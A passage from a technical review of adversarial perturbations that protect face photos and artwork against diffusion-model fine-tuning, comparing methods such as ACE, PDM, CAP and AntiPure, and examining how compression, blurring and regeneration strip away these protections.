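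*Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023) offers an explanation for why raising the initial loss can protect a person's likeness even though fine-tuning is meant to lower the loss. The perturbation makes the original model's noise estimates wrong in a certain pattern, and fine-tuning teaches the model a correction that cancels this pattern. When the model later generates a picture from pure noise, there is no perturbation to cancel, so the correction itself produces artifacts.

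To check this, they compared the original model's errors on protected photos with the fine-tuned model's errors on clean ones. For their own method, the cosine between the two was -0.30, so the errors pointed in partly opposite directions, as expected if the fine-tuned model had learned a correction. This is suggestive, but a single correlation can't establish the mechanism.

If the explanation is right, a perturbation that causes a different error in every photo wastes much of its effect, because the model learns several corrections that may conflict. Zheng and colleagues therefore give every photo the same target. Their method, Attacking with Consistent Errors (ACE), minimizes

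$$\lVert \hat\epsilon_p - \mathcal{T} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat\epsilon_p$ is the surrogate's noise estimate for the protected photo and $\mathcal{T}$ is the latent of a busy, high-contrast repeating pattern. They chose the pattern from research on images that people find unpleasant to look at. Le and colleagues had also tried a shared target, with almost no effect: ISM on VGGFace2 fell only from 0.63 to 0.57 or 0.58. Their target was an ordinary image of another person, which probably gave the model nothing disruptive to learn.

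In ACE's own tests, which used 20 photos each of five people and a small perturbation budget of 4/255, the detector found no face in any generated picture, while ASPL reached a face detection failure rate (FDFR) of 0.33. ACE's result depended heavily on its design choices. A different pattern lowered the FDFR to 0.75, and adding an encoder term lowered it to 0.07. When 1,304 members of an artists' community compared outputs under the two protections, they picked the ACE output as the worse one in only 55% of examples.

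### Why matching a target can help the attacker

Park and colleagues found a flaw in targets of this kind. They start from the residual $r$, the noise estimate minus the true noise. At the generator's original weights, $r$ doesn't depend on which parameters the attacker will train, so a defender can target it without knowing that choice.

The defender picks a target image and computes its residual on the surrogate, averaged over many timesteps and noise samples. Call this average $r_t$, and call the residual of the protected photo $r_p$. The obvious next step is to make $r_p$ match $r_t$ by minimizing the squared distance between them, which expands to

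$$\lVert r_p - r_t \rVert_2^2 = \lVert r_p \rVert_2^2 - 2\langle r_p, r_t\rangle + \lVert r_t \rVert_2^2$$

The last term is constant. The middle term falls when the residual grows in the target direction, as the defender wants. But the first term, $\lVert r_p \rVert_2^2$, is the same loss that the attacker's training minimizes, so the defender helps the attacker by reducing it.

For example, suppose the target is $r_t = (1, 0)$ and the photo's current residual is $r_p = (0, 4)$, so the squared distance between them is 17. One perturbation would change the residual to $(1, 4)$, which adds the whole target pattern and reduces the squared distance to 16. Another would change it to $(0, 2)$, which adds nothing in the target direction but reduces the squared distance to 5. The second perturbation is better under exact matching, even though it lowers the attacker's loss on the photo from 16 to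 4.

A longer target reduces the problem. If the defender multiplies $r_t$ by a large number $s$, divides the expression by $2s$ and leaves out the constant, she gets

$$\frac{\lVert r_p \rVert_2^2}{2s} - \langle r_p, r_t\rangle$$

As $s$ grows, the harmful term vanishes and only the push along the target remains. Dividing by the length of $r_t$, so that only its direction matters, gives the target residual projection (TRP) loss:

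$$L_{TRP} = -\frac{\langle r_p, r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert_2} = -\lVert r_p\rVert_2 \cos\angle(r_p, r_t)$$

In the example, the residual $(1, 4)$ now gets the better score of -1, and $(0, 2)$ gets 0.

Park and colleagues tested both versions with the same target residual on ten people from CelebA-HQ:

| Budget | Exact matching: size of residual | Exact matching: FSS | Projection: size of residual | Projection: FSS |
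|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| 2/255 | 38.6 | 0.434 | 43.0 | 0.405 |
| 4/255 | 36.9 | 0.464 | 46.0 | 0.338 |
| 8/255 | 34.5 | 0.457 | 49.8 | 0.134 |
| 12/255 | 33.2 | 0.360 | 52.1 | 0.069 |
| 16/255 | 32.5 | 0.316 | 53.7 | 0.035 |

Exact matching reduced the residual at every perturbation budget. At budgets up to 8/255, the generated faces resembled the person more than they did without protection.

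A large residual isn't enough either. AdvDM, which raises the loss in no particular direction, gave the largest residual of all (57.4) but still had an FSS of 0.346. The choice of direction also matters. When Park and colleagues applied the projection to ACE's target, the latent of the pattern, the FSS was 0.247, hardly better than the 0.255 from ACE's squared error. Only combining the projection with the target image's residual brought the FSS below 0.1. These results fit Zheng and colleagues' explanation that a shared error pattern causes the damage, although Park and colleagues did not test that mechanism directly.

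### Replacing the search with a trained network

PGD has to start over for every photo. To avoid this, Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model, the protective diffusion model (PDM), to generate perturbations instead of pictures. They first ran PGD with the TRP loss on 10,000 images and trained the PDM to imitate the results. They then trained it further on the TRP loss directly, using its own perturbations, some of which they first altered with simulated compression, resizing or added noise. For a new photo, the PDM starts from random noise and refines it into a perturbation in 50 steps.

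The main comparison covered 20 people from CelebA-HQ, with four photos each and a perturbation budget of 12/255. The attacker trained a LoRA add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the photos as published. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close a protected photo is to the original, in decibels. Higher values mean a less visible change.

| Protection | Seconds for one photo | PSNR | FSS |
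|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.443 |
| SDS | 5.5 | 35.6 | 0.498 |
| RID | 0.3 | 34.9 | 0.362 |
| CAAT | 30 | 34.9 | 0.346 |
| AdvDM | 11 | 35.2 | 0.345 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 34.6 | 0.331 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (ASPL) | 92 | 34.8 | 0.311 |
| ACE | 34 | 35.5 | 0.185 |
| Mist | 11 | 34.7 | 0.152 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 | 34.6 | 0.151 |
| PDM, perturbation scaled down | 1.0 | 35.1 | 0.084 |
| PDM | 1.0 | 33.6 | 0.061 |

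At full strength, PDM alters photos more visibly than any other method in the table, but the scaled-down version still beats every baseline at a similar PSNR. The advantage comes mostly from the TRP loss rather than the network. On ten of the people, plain PGD with the same loss scored 0.069, compared with 0.070 for PDM. The network mainly saves time, since PGD needs about ten seconds per photo.

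The test favored the defender in one respect, because the surrogate and the attacker's generator were both Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, PDM didn't require the attacker's prompt, since Park and colleagues computed everything with an empty one. The detector still found a face in about 61% of the pictures, but the average similarity was only 0.106, below common thresholds for a match. Park and colleagues report averages, so the result for the least protected person is unknown. They also didn't have people judge the pictures.

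The ranking of the older methods is much less certain than it looks in the table. PhotoGuard is the best baseline here, but Zheng and colleagues found that it gave no identity protection (ISM 0.72, compared with 0.69 for clean photos). ACE's FDFR was 1.00 in their experiment and 0.14 in this one. Zheng and colleagues used a smaller budget and gave the attacker 20 photos instead of four, and either difference could change the ranking.

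Ye and colleagues compared eight methods developed by other researchers and concluded that none was best on all measures or at all budgets. SimAC, which selects the timesteps where a perturbation has the most effect, damaged the quality of generated pictures most at a budget of 4/255, and MetaCloak damaged it most at 16/255. They also found large differences between individuals, which they attribute mainly to how sensitive DreamBooth is to the photos it is given. They measured the quality of the generated pictures but not their likeness to the person, so the comparison can't show which method best hides a face.

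### How visible the change may be

Le and colleagues measured how the budget affects the visibility of the change and the protection ASPL gives. The PSNR values are for VGGFace2, and each other cell again lists FDFR, ISM and FSS.

| Budget | PSNR | VGGFace2 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.07 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.10 / 0.68 / 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 48.7 | 0.08 / 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.67 / 0.60 |
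| 0.03 | 38.4 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.60 / 0.53 |
| 0.05 (default) | 34.6 | 0.63 / 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 28.8 | 0.76 / 0.21 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.36 / 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 26.0 | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 0.25 / 0.04 |

A perturbation of size 0.01 gives almost no protection. Le and colleagues call the defense effective from 0.03, which is true on VGGFace2, but on CelebA-HQ it takes about 0.10 to match the protection that 0.05 gives on VGGFace2. A perturbation of 0.10 is easy to see on skin.

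Budgets from different studies are hard to compare because the same number can mean different amounts of change to the photo. Zheng and colleagues convert the default budget of 0.05 into 8/255, while Mi, Tang and colleagues convert it into 11/255 in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations*. Mi and colleagues got a PSNR of 33.7 when they ran Anti-DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ at 8/255. Park and colleagues report 34.8 for the same method and dataset at 12/255, although a larger budget should give a lower value. The likely reason is that some software stores colors on a scale from -1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which halves the real change for the same stated budget. It is therefore safer to compare results by PSNR and by looking at the photos themselves.

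Mi and colleagues consider the usual budgets unacceptable to people who own face photos, and they propose to protect only part of the picture. The user marks the region that matters, such as the face. PGD raises the denoising error inside that region and lowers it elsewhere:

$$\lVert \Delta \odot m \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta \odot (1-m) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true noise minus the estimate, $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies location by location. The method, VCPro, also looks for the least visible perturbation that pushes this quantity past a set level, instead of the strongest one within the budget. It penalizes broad changes in shade because people notice them more readily than fine texture.

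In a study with 50 participants, VCPro's photos won 68 to 96% of the votes against photos from five other methods. But participants preferred the untouched originals to VCPro's photos in 64% of VGGFace2 comparisons and 77% of CelebA-HQ comparisons, so the change was still noticeable. The evidence for protection is weaker. DreamBooth pictures made from VCPro's photos scored 2.06 for quality on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 under Anti-DreamBooth and 3.95 without protection. Participants recognized more than 95% of the pictures as synthetic, but Mi and colleagues did not ask whether participants could tell who was in them.

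The visibility of a perturbation affects how well it protects a person as well as how the photo looks. *DDAP* notes that people choose good-looking photos for fine-tuning and tend to leave out those with obvious disturbances. If a person has published both protected and clean photos, an attacker can recognize the conspicuous perturbations and use only the clean photos.

### Time per photo

Almost any of these methods is practical for four photos, but the differences in computing time become large for an album. Park and colleagues timed each method on one consumer graphics card and separated the preparation for each person from the work on each photo. MetaCloak, which trains a pool of surrogates so that its perturbations survive changes to the photo, needs about 18 minutes of preparation and then almost 10 minutes per photo. The 1,667 seconds in the comparison include both.

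At those rates, an album of 300 photos would take about 49 hours with MetaCloak, 2.7 hours with Anti-DreamBooth, 21 minutes with PhotoGuard and 5 minutes with PDM. Developing PDM took about 34 hours of computation, but its developers do this only once for all users. With five refinement steps instead of 50, PDM takes 0.16 seconds per photo and still outperforms every baseline.

PDM also uses less memory than the methods that search separately for each photo, 2.8 gigabytes compared with 4.6 to 18.6, so it can run on cheaper hardware. This also helps privacy, because someone who can't run the protection at home has to send the unprotected photos to a service that can.

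### Protecting a set of photos together

Personalization learns what a set of photos has in common, yet most protection methods compute each photo's perturbation independently. *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed the consequence using visible marks. When every training photo carried the same mark, it appeared in the generated pictures, but when each photo carried a different mark, none of them appeared. The same happened with artistic styles.

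Their method, Cross-image Anti-Personalization (CAP), therefore gives the protected photos a similar texture. It passes each photo through VGG-19, an image recognition network, and arranges the features from a layer into a table $f(x)$ with one row per feature and one column per location. The Gram matrix

$$G(x) = f(x)\,f(x)^\top$$

then records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. Because it adds up over all locations, it captures texture and style but not the position of anything in the picture. If $\bar{G}$ is the average matrix over the set, CAP uses PGD to maximize

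$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i)\; -\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G(x_i+\delta_i)-\bar{G}\rVert_2^2$$

The left-hand sum is the usual denoising loss, and the other term penalizes photos whose texture differs from the rest. In the later PGD rounds, CAP tries values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 and keeps the one that raises the denoising loss most. This search takes a lot of computation, and the study gives no running times. The search also improves protection only slightly, with an FDFR of 0.88 and an ISM of 0.043, compared with 0.85 and 0.044 for a fixed value of 100.

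CAP had the highest FDFR and the lowest ISM in a comparison with eight other methods, on about 50 people from each dataset. On CelebA-HQ its ISM was 0.043, and the best competing score was 0.082. On VGGFace2 the gap was much smaller, at 0.081 against 0.082. Pictures without a face count as zero in this study, so its ISM works like FSS. The comparison has no unprotected baseline, so it can't show how much of the likeness each method removed.

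SimAC, one of the competing methods, scored 0.108 on CelebA-HQ in the CAP study but 0.321 in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, with the same generator, stated budget and prompt. According to both studies, pictures without a detectable face count as zero. But only 44% of SimAC's pictures in *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* had one, so an overall average of 0.321 would require those faces to average 0.73, far above the 0.50 for unprotected pictures. The two studies may not have calculated the score in the same way. Either way, a difference of a few hundredths between methods from different studies means little.

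ACE and TRP achieve some of the same consistency with less computation, because they push every photo toward one fixed target. Photos that a person protects a year apart will therefore carry related patterns, whereas CAP computes perturbations for a set of photos that is complete from the start. However, a fixed target can also help an attacker. PDM uses the same target image for all users, so an attacker with access to the tool could use other people's photos to train a model that resists its perturbations, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with cloaks against face recognition.

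## Testing protected photos against image processing and regeneration

Most of the results so far assume the attacker trains on protected photos exactly as the defender saved them, but photos rarely stay unchanged. Social networks compress them on upload, phones resize them, and people share them as screenshots. An attacker can also process them deliberately to weaken the perturbation. Both count as purification because the effect on the perturbation doesn't depend on intent.

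### Why purification works

A perturbation has to be hard to see, so defenders put it in fine detail that viewers ignore. Compression software saves space by discarding the same kind of detail. JPEG, the most common photo format, divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from broad shading to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size $q$:

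$$c' = q\cdot\operatorname{round}(c/q)$$

The steps are usually largest for the finest patterns. Suppose the step is 20, a pattern has strength 3 in the clean photo, and the perturbation adds 5. Both 3 and 8 round to 0, so compression erases this part of the perturbation. If the clean strength were 7, adding 5 would change the rounded result from 0 to 20, enlarging the change from 5 to 20. Compression therefore erases some parts of a perturbation and distorts others. Because the defender computed the parts to work together, the distorted version usually does much less harm to the attacker's training.

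Blurring and shrinking replace pixels with averages of their neighbors. Neighboring pixels in a face mostly have similar colors, so averaging changes the face little, while a perturbation that raises one pixel and lowers the next largely cancels out. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, use this redundancy in natural pictures to explain why processing often removes the protection while preserving the face.

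Regeneration goes further. In its usual form, it adds random noise to the photo and has a diffusion model remove the noise again. If $x$ is the clean photo and $\delta$ the perturbation, the noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The clean photo gives the same expression without $\delta$, so the two noisy pictures differ only by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\delta$. Once the noise is much larger than this difference, the noisy picture contains almost no usable trace of the perturbation, and the denoiser fills in fine detail from what it learned about ordinary photos. The shape of a face extends over many pixels, so it remains visible under noise that hides small changes to single pixels. Too much noise also alters the face, so an attacker can add only a limited amount.

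*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares regenerated versions of clean and protected photos. The regenerated versions varied much more than the clean and protected originals differed from each other. More noise made the two groups of regenerated photos harder to distinguish.

### Ordinary compression, blurring and resizing

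Anti-DreamBooth (2023) tested ordinary image processing on protected VGGFace2 photos in the convenient setting, where the surrogate model matches the attacker's generator. Level 1 is the lightest processing and level 4 is the heaviest. The last column is the product of the published averages.

| Processing before training | FDFR | ISM | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Blur, level 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
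| Blur, level 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Blur, level 3 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Blur, level 4 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| JPEG, level 1 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| JPEG, level 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| JPEG, level 3 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| JPEG, level 4 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| No protection and no processing | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The lightest compression undid about 59% of the protection, measured by FSS, and the heaviest blur undid 92%. The developers nevertheless concluded that processing weakened the defense only slightly, because BRISQUE, an automatic score for general picture quality, stayed poor in every case. But a model trained on blurred or heavily compressed photos will produce poor pictures anyway, and the test did not include unprotected photos processed the same way. A second score, for face quality, recovered completely at JPEG level 3. The pictures may have looked worse than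 those from a model trained on unprotected photos, but they showed the right person almost as well.

Sun and colleagues studied what happens when a protected photo goes through one kind of processing after another, as when a website compresses it and a phone then shrinks it to fit the screen. They used 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ and eight protection methods, four meant to stop software from editing a face and four meant to stop talking-face systems, which animate a portrait to match a voice recording. They compared the output from a protected photo with the output from a clean one using SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure and reaches 1 when they are identical. A high value means that the protection made little difference.

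| Protection | Use it should prevent | SSIM without processing | SSIM after compression and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | Editing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DF-RAP | Editing | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceShield | Editing | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| AdvDM | Talking face | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Mist | Talking face | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking face | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Talking face | 0.47 | 0.70 |

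DF-RAP, which was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply, held up relatively well against compression alone but lost most of its effect when resizing followed. FaceLock kept most of its effect. Anti-Forgery and FaceShield had changed the edited pictures comparatively little even before processing.

Each of these systems produces an output from a portrait without fine-tuning a model on it. Personalization training combines several photos over hundreds of steps, which might average out what is left of the perturbations or amplify a pattern that the photos share. The figures therefore can't be carried over to DreamBooth or LoRA. They do show that a protection can pass when each kind of processing is tested separately and still fail when two occur in a row, which is common for photos online.

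### Computing perturbations that survive processing

A defender can prepare for processing by including it in the search for the perturbation. Instead of raising the surrogate's loss on the protected photo itself, she raises the average loss over randomly processed versions of it:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[L(\theta;\,\phi(x+\delta))\right]$$

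Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of likely kinds of processing, and $\phi$ is drawn from it at random. A change that disappears under blur adds nothing to the average when $\phi$ is a blur, so the search favors changes that persist. MetaCloak computes each perturbation this way, which is partly why it takes minutes per photo.

Park and colleagues do this extra work only once, by including processed photos in the training of PDM. Compression involves rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient can't show how to improve the network. They therefore compress the photo but calculate the gradient as if compression had left it unchanged.

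They repeated part of their main comparison using processed photos of ten of the 20 people. They also processed the unprotected photos, which the Anti-DreamBooth test did not do. The table gives FSS. "PDM, plain" is the same network trained without processed photos.

| Processing | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM, plain | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
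| JPEG | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.123 |
| Resizing | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.292 | 0.176 |
| Resizing by another formula | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.372 | 0.315 | 0.204 | 0.141 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| WebP, another compressed format | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.221 |

PhotoGuard was the best of the older methods on unprocessed photos, where it reduced FSS by 58%, but after JPEG compression the reduction was 3%. MetaCloak's reduction was smaller to begin with and barely changed, from 21% before compression to 20% after. PhotoGuard would therefore rank far above MetaCloak in a test on unprocessed photos, but probably below it in a test on photos from a social network.

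PDM reduced FSS by 71% after JPEG compression and by 49% after conversion to WebP. It was not trained on WebP, blur or the second resizing formula, so some of its robustness extends to unfamiliar processing. Part of the robustness comes from the strength of the original perturbation, since even plain PDM beat MetaCloak in every row. Training on processed photos also improved the result on unprocessed ones. Park and colleagues suspect that the variation keeps the perturbation effective as the attacker's weights move away from the surrogate's.

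The experiment is small, and a difference of two or three hundredths between methods probably means nothing. The scores for unprotected photos alone vary between 0.400 and 0.437, although ordinary processing should not make a face easier to learn. Park and colleagues also applied each kind of processing separately, so PDM has not been tested against compression followed by resizing, the combination that defeated DF-RAP.

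PDM's robustness would still help a person whose photos go through a social network if an attacker downloads them and starts training without further preparation. It does not help against regeneration.

### Regeneration in tests with art

The most careful human evaluation of regeneration is about artistic style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Anti-DreamBooth and two tools made for artists, Glaze and Mist. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 images by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. They assumed that the attacker, a forger, had no unprotected work by the artist.

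The forger could process the images in four ways: add noise, regenerate them with a diffusion model, regenerate them with an upscaler (a model that enlarges a picture by adding plausible detail), or use a more complex method that requires access to the model's weights. For ten prompts per artist, five people compared a picture from this forger with one from a model trained on unprotected art. Some judged which picture matched the artist's style better, and others judged quality. The success rate is the share of judgments in favor of the forger's picture:

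$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{judgments that prefer the forger's picture}}{10\times 5}$$

A rate of 50% means judges saw no difference, so the protection achieved nothing. A rate near 0% means the protection spoiled almost every picture.

Of the four methods, the upscaler worked best on its own. The median success rate across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. A forger can try all four methods and keep the best picture. Judges preferred that picture to the one from unprotected art, although the forger had four attempts in this comparison and the unprotected model had one. The complex method had no significant advantage over processing the images first.

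With the upscaler, the forger's success rate was about the same for famous historical artists (42.2%) as for contemporary ones (43.5%), whose work the generator had probably seen little of in training. The rate varied a good deal between individual artists, but protection doesn't fully explain the low rates, because the forger did worst with artists whose style the model couldn't imitate well even from unprotected art. Each artist's rate is also rough, since it rests on only 50 judgments and has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

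In tests by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze lost much of its effect even when the forger did not process the images. Judges preferred 30% of the pictures made from Glaze-protected art with a common fine-tuning script, while the published results of Glaze's developers imply a rate of at most 10%. The researchers trace the difference to small variations between their script and the developers' script. The developers had also tested an upscaler and found that the protection survived, but changing one preparatory step reversed the result. A claim that a protection resists "upscaling" or "purification" may therefore hold only for the exact procedure tested.

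### Regeneration in tests with faces

Results on art may not hold for faces. A viewer may accept a loose imitation of a style, but a small change in a face's proportions can make it look like somebody else. So regeneration might in principle remove the likeness along with the perturbation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Fragile by Design* with DreamBooth and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared four protections and three kinds of purification: conventional filters that smooth a picture but keep its edges, a diffusion model called DiffPure, and GrIDPure, which regenerates overlapping parts of the photo in many small rounds. The surrogate again matched the attacker's generator. The table gives FDFR and ISM for pictures made with the training prompt. Without protection, FDFR was 0.03 and ISM was 0.69.

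| Protection | No purification | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.27 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.55 | 0 / 0.61 | 0 / 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.03 / 0.50 | 0 / 0.71 | 0 / 0.66 | 0 / 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.07 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0 / 0.67 | 0 / 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0 / 0.65 | 0 / 0.65 | 0 / 0.64 | 0 / 0.63 |

Even the filters, which involve no machine learning, removed essentially all the protection from SimAC and DisDiff. Before filtering, models trained on SimAC-protected photos produced no detectable faces when given a new portrait prompt. After filtering, the FDFR was 0.13 and the ISM 0.45, compared with 0.13 and 0.44 for unprotected photos. Anti-DreamBooth kept a little more protection, with an FDFR of 0.30 and an ISM of 0.31 after filtering under the portrait prompt.

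All of these numbers are for one person from VGGFace2. Chen and colleagues say their findings hold for the other people they tested, but they tabulate only this one, so the table doesn't show how much protection varies from person to person.

Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 50 people from each of two datasets. DreamBooth models trained on CelebA-HQ photos purified with GrIDPure had an average ISM of 0.64 when the photos had been protected with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.67 with SimAC, compared with 0.69 for clean, unpurified photos. SimAC was designed to improve on Anti-DreamBooth, but its protection again held up less well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the smoother edges of its patterns.

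Park and colleagues included two regeneration methods from earlier attacks in their tests of PDM, using the same ten people as before:

| Regeneration by | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM, plain | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upscaler | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.373 |

Without regeneration, PDM reduced FSS from 0.406 to 0.070. After the upscaler, the score was 0.411 with PDM and 0.408 without protection. The differences in the FLUX.1 row are small enough to be noise, and some protected photos gave a better likeness than unprotected ones. Regeneration also barely changed the likeness from unprotected photos, which scored 0.406 before the upscaler and 0.408 after it. These results give little reason to think that regeneration destroys the face along with the perturbation.

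Purifying protected photos also takes little time. DiffPure needed about four seconds per photo on Chen and colleagues' hardware. Sun and colleagues' method, which combines compression, resizing and existing face-restoration models, took 1.3 seconds per photo on a consumer graphics card. When an image editor was given the purified photos, the faces in its output had a similarity of 0.63 to 0.87 to those it produced from clean photos, depending on the protection. At these speeds, purifying four photos would take about 5 to 16 seconds, before a training run that lasts minutes.

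The attacker also does not need to know which protection a photo carries. Chen and colleagues note that the perturbation may be visible as stripes or ripples, and that a failed training run alerts the attacker to the protection. The attacker can then purify the photos and train again.

### General-purpose models as purifiers

Earlier attacks often relied on purpose-built software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction. They did not adapt the attack to each protection. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, three of which are watermarks (hidden marks that identify a picture's origin). The table shows the results for the model they considered the best compromise between removing the protection and preserving picture quality.

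| Scheme | What the researchers measured | Before | After regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| Mist, against imitation of style | Pictures with Van Gogh among the top three automatic guesses for the style | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN, for tracing training images | Generated pictures traced to marked images | 100% | 1.6% |
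| PRC, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE, a watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

Of the schemes in the study, only UnGANable protects faces, and it targets an older type of generator that reconstructs a face from one photo instead of training on several. Simple smoothing recovered 63% of the protected faces, so the scheme was weak even without an image-to-image model. The study is useful because it covers schemes with very different purposes and designs, but the evidence that regeneration restores personalization on faces comes from Chen, Yang, Park and their colleagues.

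One case study, which used photos of cats, is hard to interpret. People judged the quality of pictures made from Mist-protected photos after various attacks on the protection. They preferred the pictures made after regeneration by OpenAI's GPT-4o even to those made from clean photos. But they had not rated pictures from Mist-protected photos significantly worse than those from clean photos when no attack was applied, so the test can hardly show that an attack removed the protection.

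Two older versions of Stable Diffusion recovered about 63% of the faces protected with UnGANable, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 recovered 78% and 76% from the same photos. A protected photo published today will therefore become easier to purify as these models improve.

### Perturbations designed to survive regeneration

The obvious response is to account for regeneration when computing the perturbation, as MetaCloak and PDM do with compression. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable and SIREN. For UnGANable, they took 17 photos whose protection they had already broken and regenerated each one after every round of computing the perturbation, so that the next round would account for the result. Only 17% of the new perturbations survived the attack, and the value being maximized stopped improving after about four rounds. A similar attempt with SIREN also failed, with detection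 falling from 99% to zero.

These were small trials of one simple approach, so they don't rule out a better one. Yang and colleagues explain that the problem is difficult because, as with the attacker's training, tracing a pixel's influence through all the denoising steps takes a great deal of memory and computation. The regenerated image also varies randomly in the fine detail where the perturbation has to survive. Park and colleagues suggest adding regeneration to PDM's training, which would require the extra memory and computation only once, but they leave open whether this would work.

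Yang and colleagues chose to attack the regeneration model itself. If $\text{Pure}$ stands for regeneration, a defender could look for a perturbation that makes

$$\lVert \text{Pure}(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) \rVert_\infty$$

as small as possible, so that the photo comes through unchanged and the perturbation can still disrupt training. Or she could make the same quantity as large as possible, so that regeneration damages the photo. Their method, AntiPure, takes the second route. The attacker then trains on damaged photos, even though the training itself runs normally.

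Disrupting regeneration is harder than disrupting personalization. The studied regeneration models work directly on pixels, so they lack an encoder, the most vulnerable part of Stable Diffusion. Their weights also stay fixed, so a perturbed photo can't corrupt them. The noise levels used in purification are too low for the model to change the picture's overall structure, so a perturbation can influence only fine detail.

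AntiPure uses projected gradient descent to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[L_{ddpm} + \lambda_1 e^{\bar{\alpha}_t-1}L_{fre} + \lambda_2 e^{L_{err}}\right]$$

The first term is the regeneration model's ordinary denoising loss. The second, $L_{fre}$, measures fine patterns in the clean picture that the model predicts, patch by patch, and its weight grows as the noise gets weaker. The third uses

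$$L_{err} = -\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{err}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert_2^2$$

which compares the model's estimate for the correct timestep $t$ with its estimate for a wrong one, $t_{err}$. Raising this term brings the two estimates together, so the model responds less appropriately to the actual amount of noise.

The table shows ISM after purification with GrIDPure.

| Protection | CelebA-HQ, DreamBooth | CelebA-HQ, LoRA | VGGFace2, DreamBooth | VGGFace2, LoRA |
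|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 0.630 | 0.592 | 0.580 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.594 | 0.605 |
| SimAC | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.594 | 0.572 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 0.584 | 0.548 | 0.543 |

AntiPure has the lowest score in every column, with a less visible perturbation than Anti-DreamBooth. Unusually, it also became more effective with more rounds of purification. On CelebA-HQ, its ISM fell from 0.636 to 0.599 as rounds increased, while Anti-DreamBooth's rose from 0.602 to 0.639. Anti-DreamBooth would therefore protect better against an attacker who purifies lightly.

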